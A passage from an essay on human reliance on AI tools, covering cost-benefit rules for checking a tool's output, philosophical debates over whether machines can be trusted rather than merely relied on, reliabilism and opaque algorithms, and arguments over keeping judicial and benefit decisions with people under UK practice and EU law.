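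Suppose a bank uses a tool to approve or reject small loans, and the loan officer and the tool are right and wrong in the same pattern as in the 100 cases. A wrong decision costs the bank $1,000. The officer can spend $100 on extra documents, which expose a wrong recommendation half the time.

When the officer and the tool disagree, the tool is wrong in 10 cases out of 30. If the officer would otherwise follow the tool, a check prevents an average loss of 1/3 × 1/2 × $1,000, or about $167, which is more than the $100 it costs. When they agree, the tool is wrong in only 10 cases out of 70, so a check prevents an average loss of only about $71 and isn't worth doing. The bank will therefore never discover the ten loans that both got wrong, but finding them would cost more than it saves. If a wrong decision cost more than $1,400, though, the bank should check every application.

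People seem to follow some version of this rule without calculating. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a right answer matters a lot to them, as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Lee and See similarly mention the idea that operators who miss some of a machine's failures may be monitoring it optimally, given the effort constant monitoring would take. A missed failure therefore doesn't by itself show that the operator was careless.

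The rule assumes that the person who has to make the check also cares about the loss a mistake would cause. A judge who skips a call to a defendant's employer saves ten minutes, but the defendant may spend weeks in jail. If she counted his loss in full, almost any check that could reveal a wrong "high risk" label would be worth her time, but she has a long list of other cases to hear that morning.

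### What users don't know

The main objection to the second position is that people rarely know the numbers it requires. The house buyer needs to know the typical size of both errors and the correlation between them. The judge needs to know how often the tool is right about newcomers, and she can't easily work this out from her own cases, because she never learns whether the defendants she detains would have missed court.

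People also misjudge their own ability. Lee and See describe a study in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed just as well as they did. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which compares how many answers people think they got right with how many they actually did, warns that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately. Someone who overrates herself will override the tool too often, even if she knows how good it is.

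Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is about how people's neglect of base rates (how common something is) affects their reliance on AI, and uses the example of a dengue screening tool. Suppose such a tool correctly classifies 90% of people with dengue and 90% of people without it, and 50 people in 1,000 have it. It will flag 45 of the 50, but also 95 of the 950 who are well. Only about a third of the people it flags have dengue, while more than 99% of those it clears are well. A doctor who knows only that the tool is "90% accurate" would trust its positive and negative results equally.

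Lee and See point out that people who distrust a machine tend not to use it, and so learn little about what it can do. Someone who gives up on a tool after a bad first week may never find out that the week was unusual.

Defenders of the second position reply that designers and employers can supply much of the missing knowledge. Lee and See recommend showing users how a machine's past performance depends on the situation, and training them in how reliable to expect it to be. They cite work in which such training made air traffic controllers' trust in their decision aids more appropriate. They also report that people keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more than a large but constant error. People can work around mistakes they expect. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine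 may sometimes be better if its users can understand it. A tool can also display its confidence in each answer, though this helps only if the confidence is accurate.

A second reply is that the position doesn't require people to tell good advice from bad when they can't. Someone who knows only the overall scores of 80 and 70 should follow the tool every time. If she later learns that the tool does badly on newcomers, she should make an exception for them. Lee and See would give the machine final authority over some decisions that leave no time for thought.

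If this second reply is right, so is much of the first position, because people who don't know when to override a tool will often think they do. Experiments can test whether they can learn to tell. The first reply works best for a tool that does one job many times while someone counts its mistakes, as a court could do for a risk score, at least for the defendants it releases. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a person who has checked twenty of its recipes has learned very little about how reliable its advice is on whether two medicines are safe to take together.

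## The case that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Lee and See advised people to match their trust in a machine to what it can do. According to the third position, what Lee and See call trust is only confidence. A judge may have excellent reasons to rely on a risk score, but she cannot trust it, because only those who can make a commitment and answer for breaking it can be trusted.

### Disappointment and betrayal

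This view depends on the distinction between relying on someone and trusting them, which the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. But if Kant had agreed to knock at six for a neighbour who had a coach to catch, and then not bothered, the neighbour could fairly have complained that Kant let him down.

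According to Baier, people trust someone only when they rely on that person's goodwill towards them. They rely on each other's habits, fears and self-interest all the time without necessarily trusting each other, and they can keep relying on someone they no longer trust. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, for example, customers may still buy there because they have no choice, and count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They may count on the shopkeeper to be careful because he wants to make a profit, and also trust him not to want them harmed.

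Trust leaves people exposed, because anyone close enough to look after something can also damage it. Trusting someone also usually means giving them some discretion. In Baier's example, parents let a babysitter decide how to look after their child, but not whether to paint the nursery purple.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe Katherine Hawley's view that a trustworthy person is careful about making commitments and then keeps them, whatever her motives. This seems to fit professional life better than accounts that require a particular motive. A defendant can trust his lawyer to file his papers on time because she agreed to, even if she can't stand him.

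### Why a machine fails the test

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that this is a mistake. He allows that AI can meet three conditions for trust. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will get her home, it may be competent to do so, and she is certainly vulnerable if it fails. The rest of his argument runs roughly as follows:

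1. Trust is more than a prediction that someone will perform well.
2. What it adds is a belief that they will act out of goodwill, or because they have a commitment to the person who trusts them.
3. AI has no goodwill, because it feels nothing and is not moved by the fact that someone is counting on it.
4. AI cannot have such a commitment either, because nobody can properly hold it responsible for breaking one.
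5. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it.

To support the first premise, Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal trouble. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but they don't trust him if they know his motive. Ryan adds that trust can go beyond the evidence or fall short of it. The parties to a peace treaty may decide to trust people who have broken their word before, even though a forecast based on past behaviour would not justify it.

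The third premise depends on what AI systems are like, so it could become false. Ryan limits his argument to systems built for specific tasks, and chatbots now handle a wide range of tasks. But a chatbot can write both poems and tax letters without caring about the person who asked for them. Anyone who rejects the premise has to argue that some AI system has feelings.

Ryan discusses an imaginary case from the philosopher Herman Tavani that supports the fourth premise. In the case, Tavani needs to rush his wife to hospital, but the robot chauffeur in his self-driving car does not go through a red light. He feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betraying him, because its software did not allow it to do anything else.

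Joshua Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020) makes a similar argument about medicine. He compares a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine each Monday with a patient in pain who turns to the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Both depend on another person's behaviour, but only the patient trusts that person. Hatherley compares trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise, and gives two reasons why a medical AI cannot take the doctor's place. It has no motives, so it cannot have the right ones. It also cannot bear an obligation, because if it missed a fatal illness, people would blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.

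Hatherley also thinks patients could end up depending on something they cannot trust. As long as AI is a tool like a stethoscope, the patient's trust stays with the doctor who interprets it. But if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, they will have to defer to it, as the first position recommends. Hatherley's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a doctor who defers to a better diagnostic tool to help her patient recover is still acting out of goodwill, just as she is when she accepts a laboratory's blood test. Patients lose more if the hospital removes the doctor, or if she only reads out results.

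*Medical AI* (2024), a reply to Hatherley, argues that medical AI can be trustworthy under at least one philosophical account of trust. It adds that even if that account is wrong, this doesn't matter much, because people mostly care whether medical AI is reliable.

### Trustworthy by function

Simion and Kelp argue that something can be trusted even if it has no mind. People ask whether a particular self-driving car is trustworthy, and the question has an answer even though the car has no goodwill. Simion and Kelp conclude that the usual accounts of trustworthiness are modelled too closely on human beings. In their view, to be trustworthy is to be strongly disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its functions.

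A machine can have two kinds of function. Its design function is what its makers intended it to do. Its etiological function comes from its history and is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why such things still exist. Knives still exist partly because they cut, so a knife ought to cut even if its maker meant it to be blunt. Where the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. Suppose a company designs a cancer-detection system that cannot recognise the simplest, most common tumours. The system works as designed, but it isn't trustworthy, because hospitals have such systems to find tumours.

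The account also explains why different machines should meet different standards. A system that scores creditworthiness plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic system may not have this obligation to patients if no layperson could understand the explanation.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) respond to the argument about betrayal with an example of Hawley's. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may predict that he will do so tomorrow, but they have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he has no obligation to bring them. If obligation is the difference between trust and reliance, a machine that ought to work in a certain way can perhaps betray people. And if machines can't betray anyone, people who say they trust their own new car but not their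 neighbour's old one must be mistaken. Kelp and Simion think it more likely that the philosophers are wrong about trust. They also mention the American motto "In God we trust", since people who trust God generally don't think he could betray them.

Kelp and Simion's argument seems weakest where they infer a machine's obligations from its functions. A toaster should toast bread, but if it doesn't, its owner's legitimate complaint is against the shop or the manufacturer. Dong-yong Choi similarly objected that having a function doesn't oblige a machine to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that a machine only has to fulfil its function when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs violates no obligation. This narrows the obligation but doesn't explain why the toaster, rather than its maker, has one.

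Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks the account works well for cancer detection but doubts that it extends to systems whose function isn't to represent the world accurately. One of his examples is YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could fulfil that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and it would then seem to count as trustworthy on this account. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone who promptly carries out murders can be a trustworthy gang member. They add that there would still be moral reasons to change the system or stop using it.

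This is consistent, but a user who hears that a system is trustworthy still has to ask what it is trustworthy at. A chatbot that companies keep running because it gives correct answers has a different function from one they keep running because lonely people enjoy talking to it. The second could perform its function very well and still give terrible advice about a rash.

### Instruments and speakers

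A man can learn that he has a fever from a thermometer or from a doctor. He relies on the thermometer because thermometers like it have been right before. He may believe the doctor for the same reason, but she has also given him testimony, which means that she vouches for what she told him. If he asks how she knows, she owes him an answer, and if she was only guessing, he can hold it against her. Philosophers disagree about whether her vouching gives him a further reason to believe her or only shows that she is likely to have been careful.

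The same person can be someone we merely rely on or someone we trust. Kant's neighbours told the time by his daily walk, as they would by a clock, but if one of them had stopped him to ask the time, his answer would have been testimony.

A risk score is fairly clearly an instrument, and the judge should believe it as far as its record justifies. A chatbot is harder to classify because its answers take the form of testimony. Baier observes that people who ask strangers for directions trust them to give the right ones or to admit that they don't know. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and gets a warm, confident reply may easily expect the same. He can ask follow-up questions, and the chatbot will apologise if he points out a mistake. He also lets the chatbot choose which possible causes to mention, which is rather like the discretion that people give to someone they trust.

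But nobody has vouched for the answer. The company's staff never saw it, and if Ryan and Hatherley are right, the chatbot cannot vouch for anything. So the user might do better to treat the chatbot as an instrument, like a thermometer. However, a thermometer does only one job, while a chatbot does many, and its good recipes are little evidence that its medical advice is good. Its answer may also change if he words the question differently.

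Simion and Kelp's account suggests another way to judge a chatbot's answers. They think the practice of telling people things exists because it spreads knowledge, and that it malfunctions when people tell each other things they don't know. If a chatbot's function is also to spread knowledge, an answer that is true only by luck is defective, whether or not anyone vouched for it. But this standard doesn't help users tell which answers are defective.

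Sometimes a person or institution takes responsibility for what a chatbot produces. A hospital that puts one on its website to tell patients whether to eat before surgery is offering the answers as its own. A doctor who checks a chatbot's answer and passes it to her patient is giving her own testimony. If the chatbot links to a page from a national health service, the user can read the page and believe it on the health service's authority. Without such backing, the answer is closest to an unsigned note from someone who has read a great deal. It may well be right and is worth following up, but it is a poor basis for stopping a heart medicine.

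### Believing what nobody can follow

Hatherley's doctor can explain her diagnosis, but many AI systems are opaque, meaning nobody can follow the steps from the data to the answer. This objection is separate from the one about goodwill, because a program with no motives could be easy to follow, like Burgess's points for parole, and a kind person may be unable to explain a hunch. Someone who doesn't care about the word "trust" may still think it wrong to believe an answer that nobody can explain.

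The main reply is computational reliabilism, which Durán (2025) sets out in detail in *Beyond transparency*. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019), which applied the idea to computer simulations, gives the example of Peter, who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually reliable, and who needn't know how his brain does it. Durán argues that someone is similarly justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time.

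People need evidence from outside an algorithm to find out whether it is reliable. Durán calls this evidence reliability indicators and divides it into the technical performance of the algorithm, the scientific practice behind it, and the social process by which experts come to accept its results. He compares this to the way scientists come to believe what they see through a microscope. They believe it because the microscope's makers applied the laws of optics, trained people use it, and other researchers can accept or reject the findings.

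Durán doesn't think high accuracy is enough to justify believing a system's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a common measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photos. Durán still denies that anyone would be justified in believing that a man is a criminal because of his face. Developers can produce high accuracy by choosing the right data and settings. He also points out that Ptolemy's astronomy made accurate predictions even though it was wrong about how the planets move.

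Durán treats reliability as a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, so a tool's track record is only one piece of evidence for it. A judge who hears that a tool was right 95% of the time should also ask which cases it was right about and whether there is any sensible reason for it to work on the case before her.

Others would rather make the algorithm transparent. LIME, a program that explains another program's predictions, might show that a patient's sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu and that a lack of fatigue counted against it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that the explaining program may be just as opaque as the one it explains.

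Proponents of this view are right that an explanation doesn't remove a program's opacity. But by their own standard it doesn't have to, because a program that explains its outputs could also be reliable without being transparent. Experiments are needed to determine whether such explanations help people catch errors.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which process has to be reliable. Suppose the judge believes the risk score's label for one of the newcomers in the earlier example. The process she relied on is 80% reliable if it counts as "using the score" but only 70% reliable if it counts as "using the score on a newcomer". The figure might be lower still for newcomers who speak no English, and perhaps nobody has worked it out. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism.

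The judge therefore needs some way to tell when the tool is outside its reliable range. She has to decide whether to follow this label, and even if the tool is reliable for cases like this one, she can't use its reliability to decide unless she can tell that it is. Reliabilists can reply that Peter is justified in his arithmetic whether or not he can say when his counting goes wrong. That may be true of Peter's belief, but it doesn't help the judge with her decision.

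People can know a tool's limits without understanding how it works. Many digital thermometers show "Lo" when a patient is too cold for them to measure, and a medicine label may read "not for children under 12". But a chatbot may answer a question about a very rare disease as fluently as one about a cold, so its style doesn't show where its limits are.

People may sometimes have to look inside a system to find out where it works reliably. Suppose a program for reading chest X-rays has learned to recognise the portable scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients. It would do well there and badly elsewhere. Engineers who could see what it was responding to might find the fault before anyone used it in a second hospital. Testing it in the second hospital would also reveal the fault, but only if someone thought to do so. Transparency is therefore useful mainly for finding out where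 a tool can go wrong, and a widely tested tool needs less of it.

Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors need reliable knowledge before they act, but that such knowledge isn't enough to settle what to do. For example, a program may correctly predict that an operation would give a 90-year-old woman another year of life, but she may still prefer to spend the summer at home.

### What difference the word makes

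Much of this dispute does not affect how much weight a person should give to advice. Ryan would have a doctor rely on a diagnostic system to the extent that it is reliable. Kelp and Simion would too, but they would call this trust. Durán and Jongsma also speak of trusting the results of medical AI, but they mean that people can be justified in believing those results, which Ryan could accept. The choice of word may still affect who takes the blame and how carefully people check the advice.

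Ryan worries that if people call a machine trustworthy, its makers will be able to pass the blame to it. He cites Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies have always had to make sure their products don't hurt people, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decisions. His reply seems right, and it doesn't depend on his view of trust. Kelp and Simion also hold that moral norms govern how people use and modify AI, so they could blame the carmaker too.

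In practice people are more likely to blame each other than the machine. Suppose a risk score wrongly labels a man "high risk" and he spends a month in jail. The company that sold the score says the county gave it old data, the county says the judge had the final say, and the judge says the county told her to use the score. All three may be correct. Saying that nobody can trust a risk score doesn't settle which of them should answer to the man, but it does at least direct the question to them rather than to the score.

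Ryan thinks that much of what looks like trust in a machine is trust in the people behind it. People who buy things on eBay rely on its website and algorithms, but they trust the company to deal with fraud. Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) similarly argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when all its members mean well and all its machines are reliable. The health software that gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients could be an example, since it could have predicted costs accurately without anyone wishing Black patients harm.

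Still, the idea gives users something to check besides accuracy. A chatbot's record shows how it behaved in the past, but its developer can change the chatbot overnight. If the developer starts taking money from drug companies, a user who asks about painkillers has a reason to worry, and the chatbot's record would not reveal it. He may not have to trust the developer's goodwill, because he can rely partly on its wish to stay in business, as Baier's customers do with the shopkeeper. This works only if customers or regulators would find out if the developer started favouring its sponsors.

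The word "trust" may also discourage people from checking a machine's output. Some philosophers define trust as reliance with little monitoring or control, which makes it possible to trust a machine but also makes trust riskier. Between people, checking can do harm. A man who phones a restaurant to confirm that his wife is having dinner with her sister damages the relationship even if she is there. On Ryan's view, a chatbot has no feelings, so double-checking its answers can't offend it, even if a friendly manner makes the user feel awkward about doing so. Starke and Ienca report in *Misplaced trust and distrust* that sceptics also fear "ethics washing", in which organisations use moral language to make their products look more responsible than they are.

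Kelp and Simion see the opposite danger, that people who refuse to trust AI may also refuse to rely on it. They think AI is already much better than human doctors at diagnosing certain cancers. If philosophers persuade a patient that he cannot trust the system that found his tumour, he may put off treatment he needs. Which danger is greater depends on how people respond to the word "trust", and philosophical argument alone can't settle that. A hospital could reduce both dangers by telling the patient how often the system is right about tumours like his and who will answer to him if it is wrong.

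## The case that some decisions must stay with people

According to the fourth position, a county should not let a risk score decide who goes to jail, even if years of testing have shown that the score predicts missed court dates better than any of the county's judges. People who hold this view can accept that using the better predictor would lead to fewer mistakes, but they think a defendant has a right to more than a correct prediction.

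If a man is estimated to have a 30% chance of missing court, someone still has to decide whether that is enough to jail him, and records of past cases can't settle the question. However, a legislature could settle it in advance by ordering courts to detain everyone above 40%, and a machine could then apply the rule. Defenders of the fourth position therefore need further arguments for having a person at each hearing.

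### Reasons the defendant can answer

If a judge tells a man she is detaining him because he missed a hearing in March, he can produce the hospital record that shows where he was. If she gives no reason, he doesn't know what to disprove. Reasons also let other people assess the judge. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Without fear or favour*, Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, quotes Jeremy Bentham on how publicity keeps a judge "while trying under trial", and adds that appeals exist to correct mistakes.

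A language model can write reasons too. *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), an article by the Scottish law firm Brodies, objects that no thought process lies behind them for a court to examine. The stated reason may not be what produced the decision. Suppose a system cites the missed hearing as its reason for recommending jail, but would have recommended jail anyway because of the man's address. Even if he showed that he hadn't missed the hearing, he could still go to jail.

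Judges may also misstate their reasons, for example by citing a defendant's missed hearing when they really disliked his manner. Machines have an advantage here, because a court can run the same file again without the missed hearing and see whether the answer changes. With a simple formula such as Burgess's points for parole, the reasons are complete and anyone can check the sum. The argument about hidden reasons therefore counts against opaque systems more than against machines in general. It fits well with *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021), which proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process (the legal guarantee of a fair procedure).

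### Someone to answer for the decision

In his speech *AI and Civil Justice*, Lord Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, points out that judges swear an oath and follow professional ethical standards. The AI platforms, by contrast, belong to a few large companies, mostly American, that owe the United Kingdom no loyalty. Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence* reports a related warning from Sharp that courts could lose their independence if they came to depend on a small number of AI systems.

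A court that adopted a machine could answer for the machine's mistakes, as a hospital answers for its blood tests. Judges aren't fully accountable either, since a man who is wrongly jailed usually can't sue the judge. The argument for keeping a human judge is stronger if it rests on attention to the individual rather than on accountability. An official who approves a system answers for thousands of cases at once without having considered each defendant's. When a judge signs a jail order after a proper hearing, one identifiable person has considered the defendant's case and decided that he should go to jail.

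### Mercy

Unlike Professor Glotz's broken leg, which was a reason to correct a prediction, mercy can be a reason to set a prediction aside even if it is right. A judge might agree that a woman will probably miss her next hearing but still release her for two weeks because her father is dying.

Briggs describes judges as dispensing "justice, equity and mercy", where equity roughly means softening a rule that would be unjust in a particular case. He suggests that people may be better at this than robots. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, goes further. He thinks AI should never take over judging from people, because it lacks a judge's ability to empathise (*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Irish Legal News).

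A programmer could write a rule that releases anyone with a dying parent, but the next case might involve a dying neighbour who raised the defendant. A judge can respond to a case that nobody foresaw, and a language model might too, since it can read about the neighbour and write that the circumstances are exceptional. The remaining difference is that the judge knows what it is like to lose a parent, but it's not obvious that this matters to the woman, who would presumably accept the two weeks from either.

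Mercy is also uneven. If one judge would release the woman and another would not, her time with her father depends on which judge hears her case. Defenders of mercy have to accept some of this unevenness, because judges who are allowed to depart from the usual pattern will sometimes do so for bad reasons.

### Moral conclusions on another's word

Moral deference means accepting a moral conclusion because someone else holds it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat. A reliable friend tells her it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking the question through. Hills allows that Eleanor may know this, but not that she understands why. To understand, she would have to be able to explain the reason in her own words and work out the answer in similar cases.

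A judge who accepts a system's estimate that a man will miss court is deferring to it on a question of fact. If she also accepts its conclusion that jailing him would be just, she is in Eleanor's position. She couldn't explain the decision to him, and if his lawyer mentioned that he cares for a disabled brother, she wouldn't know whether that should change the decision.

David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that someone unsure what is right should defer to an adviser they know to be more reliable, because refusing puts other people at greater risk of being wronged. This seems right about Eleanor's animals, and it applies even more strongly to a judge, since the defendant would bear the consequences if she insisted on working things out herself. But Enoch's reply requires an adviser known to be more reliable about morality. A county can count missed court dates, but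 nobody has a count of how many past detentions were just. Even with a reliable adviser, a judge who has to give reasons would need to understand them.

### A right to a human decision, or to a good one

Many governments already endorse something like a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those whose guidelines call for review of important automated decisions by people who have the final say. Shany (2023) finds that earlier advocates of new human rights justified them with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision evidently has political support, but its moral basis is less clear.

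Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that no jurisdiction has precisely defined such a right. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq examines the possible justifications for the right, finds each inadequate, and suggests that people should instead insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

One way to test his conclusion is to imagine a machine that meets all the demands above. Its stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision, a named official reads each file and is accountable for the order, the machine is merciful when a good judge would be, and its moral conclusions survive scrutiny. If a defendant would have no remaining complaint, then the right to a human decision is just a right to a good decision.

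Most of his complaints do disappear. He might still object that the machine can't be jailed, while a judge lives under the same laws as the defendant and could one day be tried herself. Some people think that only an equal should be able to take away someone's liberty, which is part of the appeal of juries. Better decisions wouldn't satisfy them, so here the right to a human judge doesn't depend on who decides more accurately. But if the county's judges wrongly jail 20 people a year and the machine would wrongly jail 10, then ten more people are wrongly jailed each year so that everyone can be judged by an equal. And if the right belongs to the defendant, he should presumably be able to waive it.

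Courts also have a special reason to keep people in charge of the final decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture he gave in 2026 as head of civil justice in England and Wales, Sir Geoffrey Vos observes that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a final judicial decision is that person's last chance to challenge it. If the court used a similar system, it might repeat the mistake being challenged. This is a good argument for a human court of appeal, even if machines decide most cases better, but it doesn't show that a person must decide every case first.

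### The case for a machine judge

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that people should assess an AI judge by its output. If a program writes opinions that persuade expert readers at least as well as those of human judges, he sees no good reason to reject it for how it produces them. People already assess human judges in much the same way, since nobody can look inside a judge's head. A defender of the fourth position can reply that a persuasive opinion might still be wrong, although this is equally true of human judges' opinions.

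Human judges are also slow. Legal Futures reports that the number of open cases in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, doubled between 2019 and 2025. Briggs mentions a backlog of about 80 million cases in Brazil, where judges make an average of nine decisions per working day. A long wait can itself be an injustice, as when a man spends a year in jail before a jury acquits him.

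Delay can matter more than accuracy. Suppose 1,000 tenants are each owed a $500 deposit. A human court would decide 90% of claims correctly, but the cost and the two-year wait would deter all but 300 tenants from filing, so 270 would get their money. A free machine that gave same-day decisions but was right only 80% of the time would get 800 tenants their money if all 1,000 used it. If some claims were bad, the machine would also wrongly order more landlords to pay, because it would decide more claims.

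Human judges can be biased as well as slow. Vos (2026), in his lecture *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, says that both language models and people are prone to bias, and warns against "illogically holding AI to a different standard". Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the argument that machines should decide because humans are flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Those considerations are a reason to compare judges and machines on more than error rates, but they don't excuse a judge's bias.

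### Whether an AI hearing seems fair

Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, calls AI in the courts a "public trust" issue, as Botsford (2026) reports in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*. Courts depend on the losing side to accept their decisions, so it matters whether people think an AI judge is fair.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. With everything else equal, people rated the human judge's proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the person a hearing and when people could understand its decision. In some circumstances, people rated an AI proceeding with these features as no less fair than a human one.

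The preference for human judges had more to do with expected accuracy and thoroughness than with distinctively human qualities such as empathy. This is a problem for the fourth position, because people who prefer human judges for their accuracy may change their minds once machines have a better record. The participants were judging imaginary cases, though, and might feel differently if their own liberty were at stake. People may also be wrong about what is fair. For example, giving a defendant a hearing before a machine that ignores everything he says might raise the machine's fairness ratings without helping him.

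### Where senior judges draw the line

English judges broadly agree that AI can help with their work. Lady Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, said she wanted AI to do "the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that the judiciary's position statement of October 2026 says AI must not determine the outcome of a case. Several judges have nevertheless discussed which cases a machine might one day decide.

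Vos draws the line mainly at consent. In his Sydney lecture he noted that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. He expects litigants to accept machine decisions once these prove as reliable as human ones, and he suggests starting with tasks such as assessing damages for personal injury. But he opposes imposing a machine's judgment on people without their fully informed consent, and he thinks an AI can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. He had said earlier, in Edinburgh, that human judges would still be needed for final appeals about basic rights and for developing the law, and that people need time and other people's help to accept a decision that a machine made in seconds.

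Briggs divides cases by what is at stake. He guesses that taxpayers would let a robot settle a dispute about a second-hand kettle, but would want a human judge if they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children. He calls this a "democratic question" because the answer depends on what the public wants and is prepared to pay for, and he doesn't think judges should decide it.

Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, combined these ideas in a speech in November 2026. *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026) reports his suggestion that parties might agree to let AI decide a particular class of dispute, since people can already waive their Article 6 rights if they act voluntarily and know what they are giving up. He also suggested that AI might make first decisions in areas such as planning and welfare, subject to review by a human court. He thought experiments might also be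 possible in low-value civil disputes, but called serious criminal proceedings "plainly a very different matter".

Consent is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A builder and a supplier who choose an AI arbitrator in their contract are making a real choice, but an injured woman offered a machine today or a judge in two years may accept the machine only because she can't pay her rent. Vos himself expects acceptance to become automatic as people notice how much cheaper and faster the machine is. Courts that rely on consent also need to keep the wait for a human judge short enough that people can realistically refuse the machine.

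### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR does not cover criminal courts' handling of criminal cases, which falls under a separate directive.

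The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee approve each decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On this reasoning, the test is how far the human relies on the score, not whether a human is involved. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*, the GDPR gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review after the event.

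The EU's AI Act classes AI that helps judges to research or apply the law as high-risk, and Article 14 requires such systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and must be aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and those for court systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. The Act does not ban AI from advising judges, as Vos points out.

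### The person who only signs

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to use AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The plan aims to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The AI recommends whether to approve, deny or modify a claim, and a human referee reviews the recommendation. A referee who agrees just signs it. One who disagrees has to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy, so even a conscientious referee with a long list of cases has a reason to agree.

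Vos expects the same of judges. If a judge receives 1,000 decisions to approve, he says, pressure of time and money will lead her to approve them. Reviewing them all would take her 375 eight-hour days at three hours each, but only about ten days at five minutes each. Sales warned that the human in the loop could gradually become a rubber stamp, especially when the machine is usually right. He also worried that courts would insist on human checks while lawyers lost the training they need to carry them out.

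The fourth position implies that a person who only signs a machine's decision protects nobody. The machine has supplied the reasons, nobody has considered whether to be merciful, and the referee takes the blame for a decision she didn't really make. This may be worse than openly automating the decision, because the claimant wrongly believes that someone has read his file. Briggs asks whether a litigant who expects a human judge really gets one if the judge merely approves an AI's draft.

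Anyone who argues that a judge must make certain decisions should therefore also argue for giving her enough time to review them before she signs. The American Arbitration Association's AI process for construction disputes includes a review of this kind. Brodies explains that the parties first correct the AI's summaries of their arguments. A human arbitrator, who can read everything the AI read, then reviews and corrects its draft before issuing the decision. Whether arbitrators have enough time to do this properly depends on how many drafts they receive.

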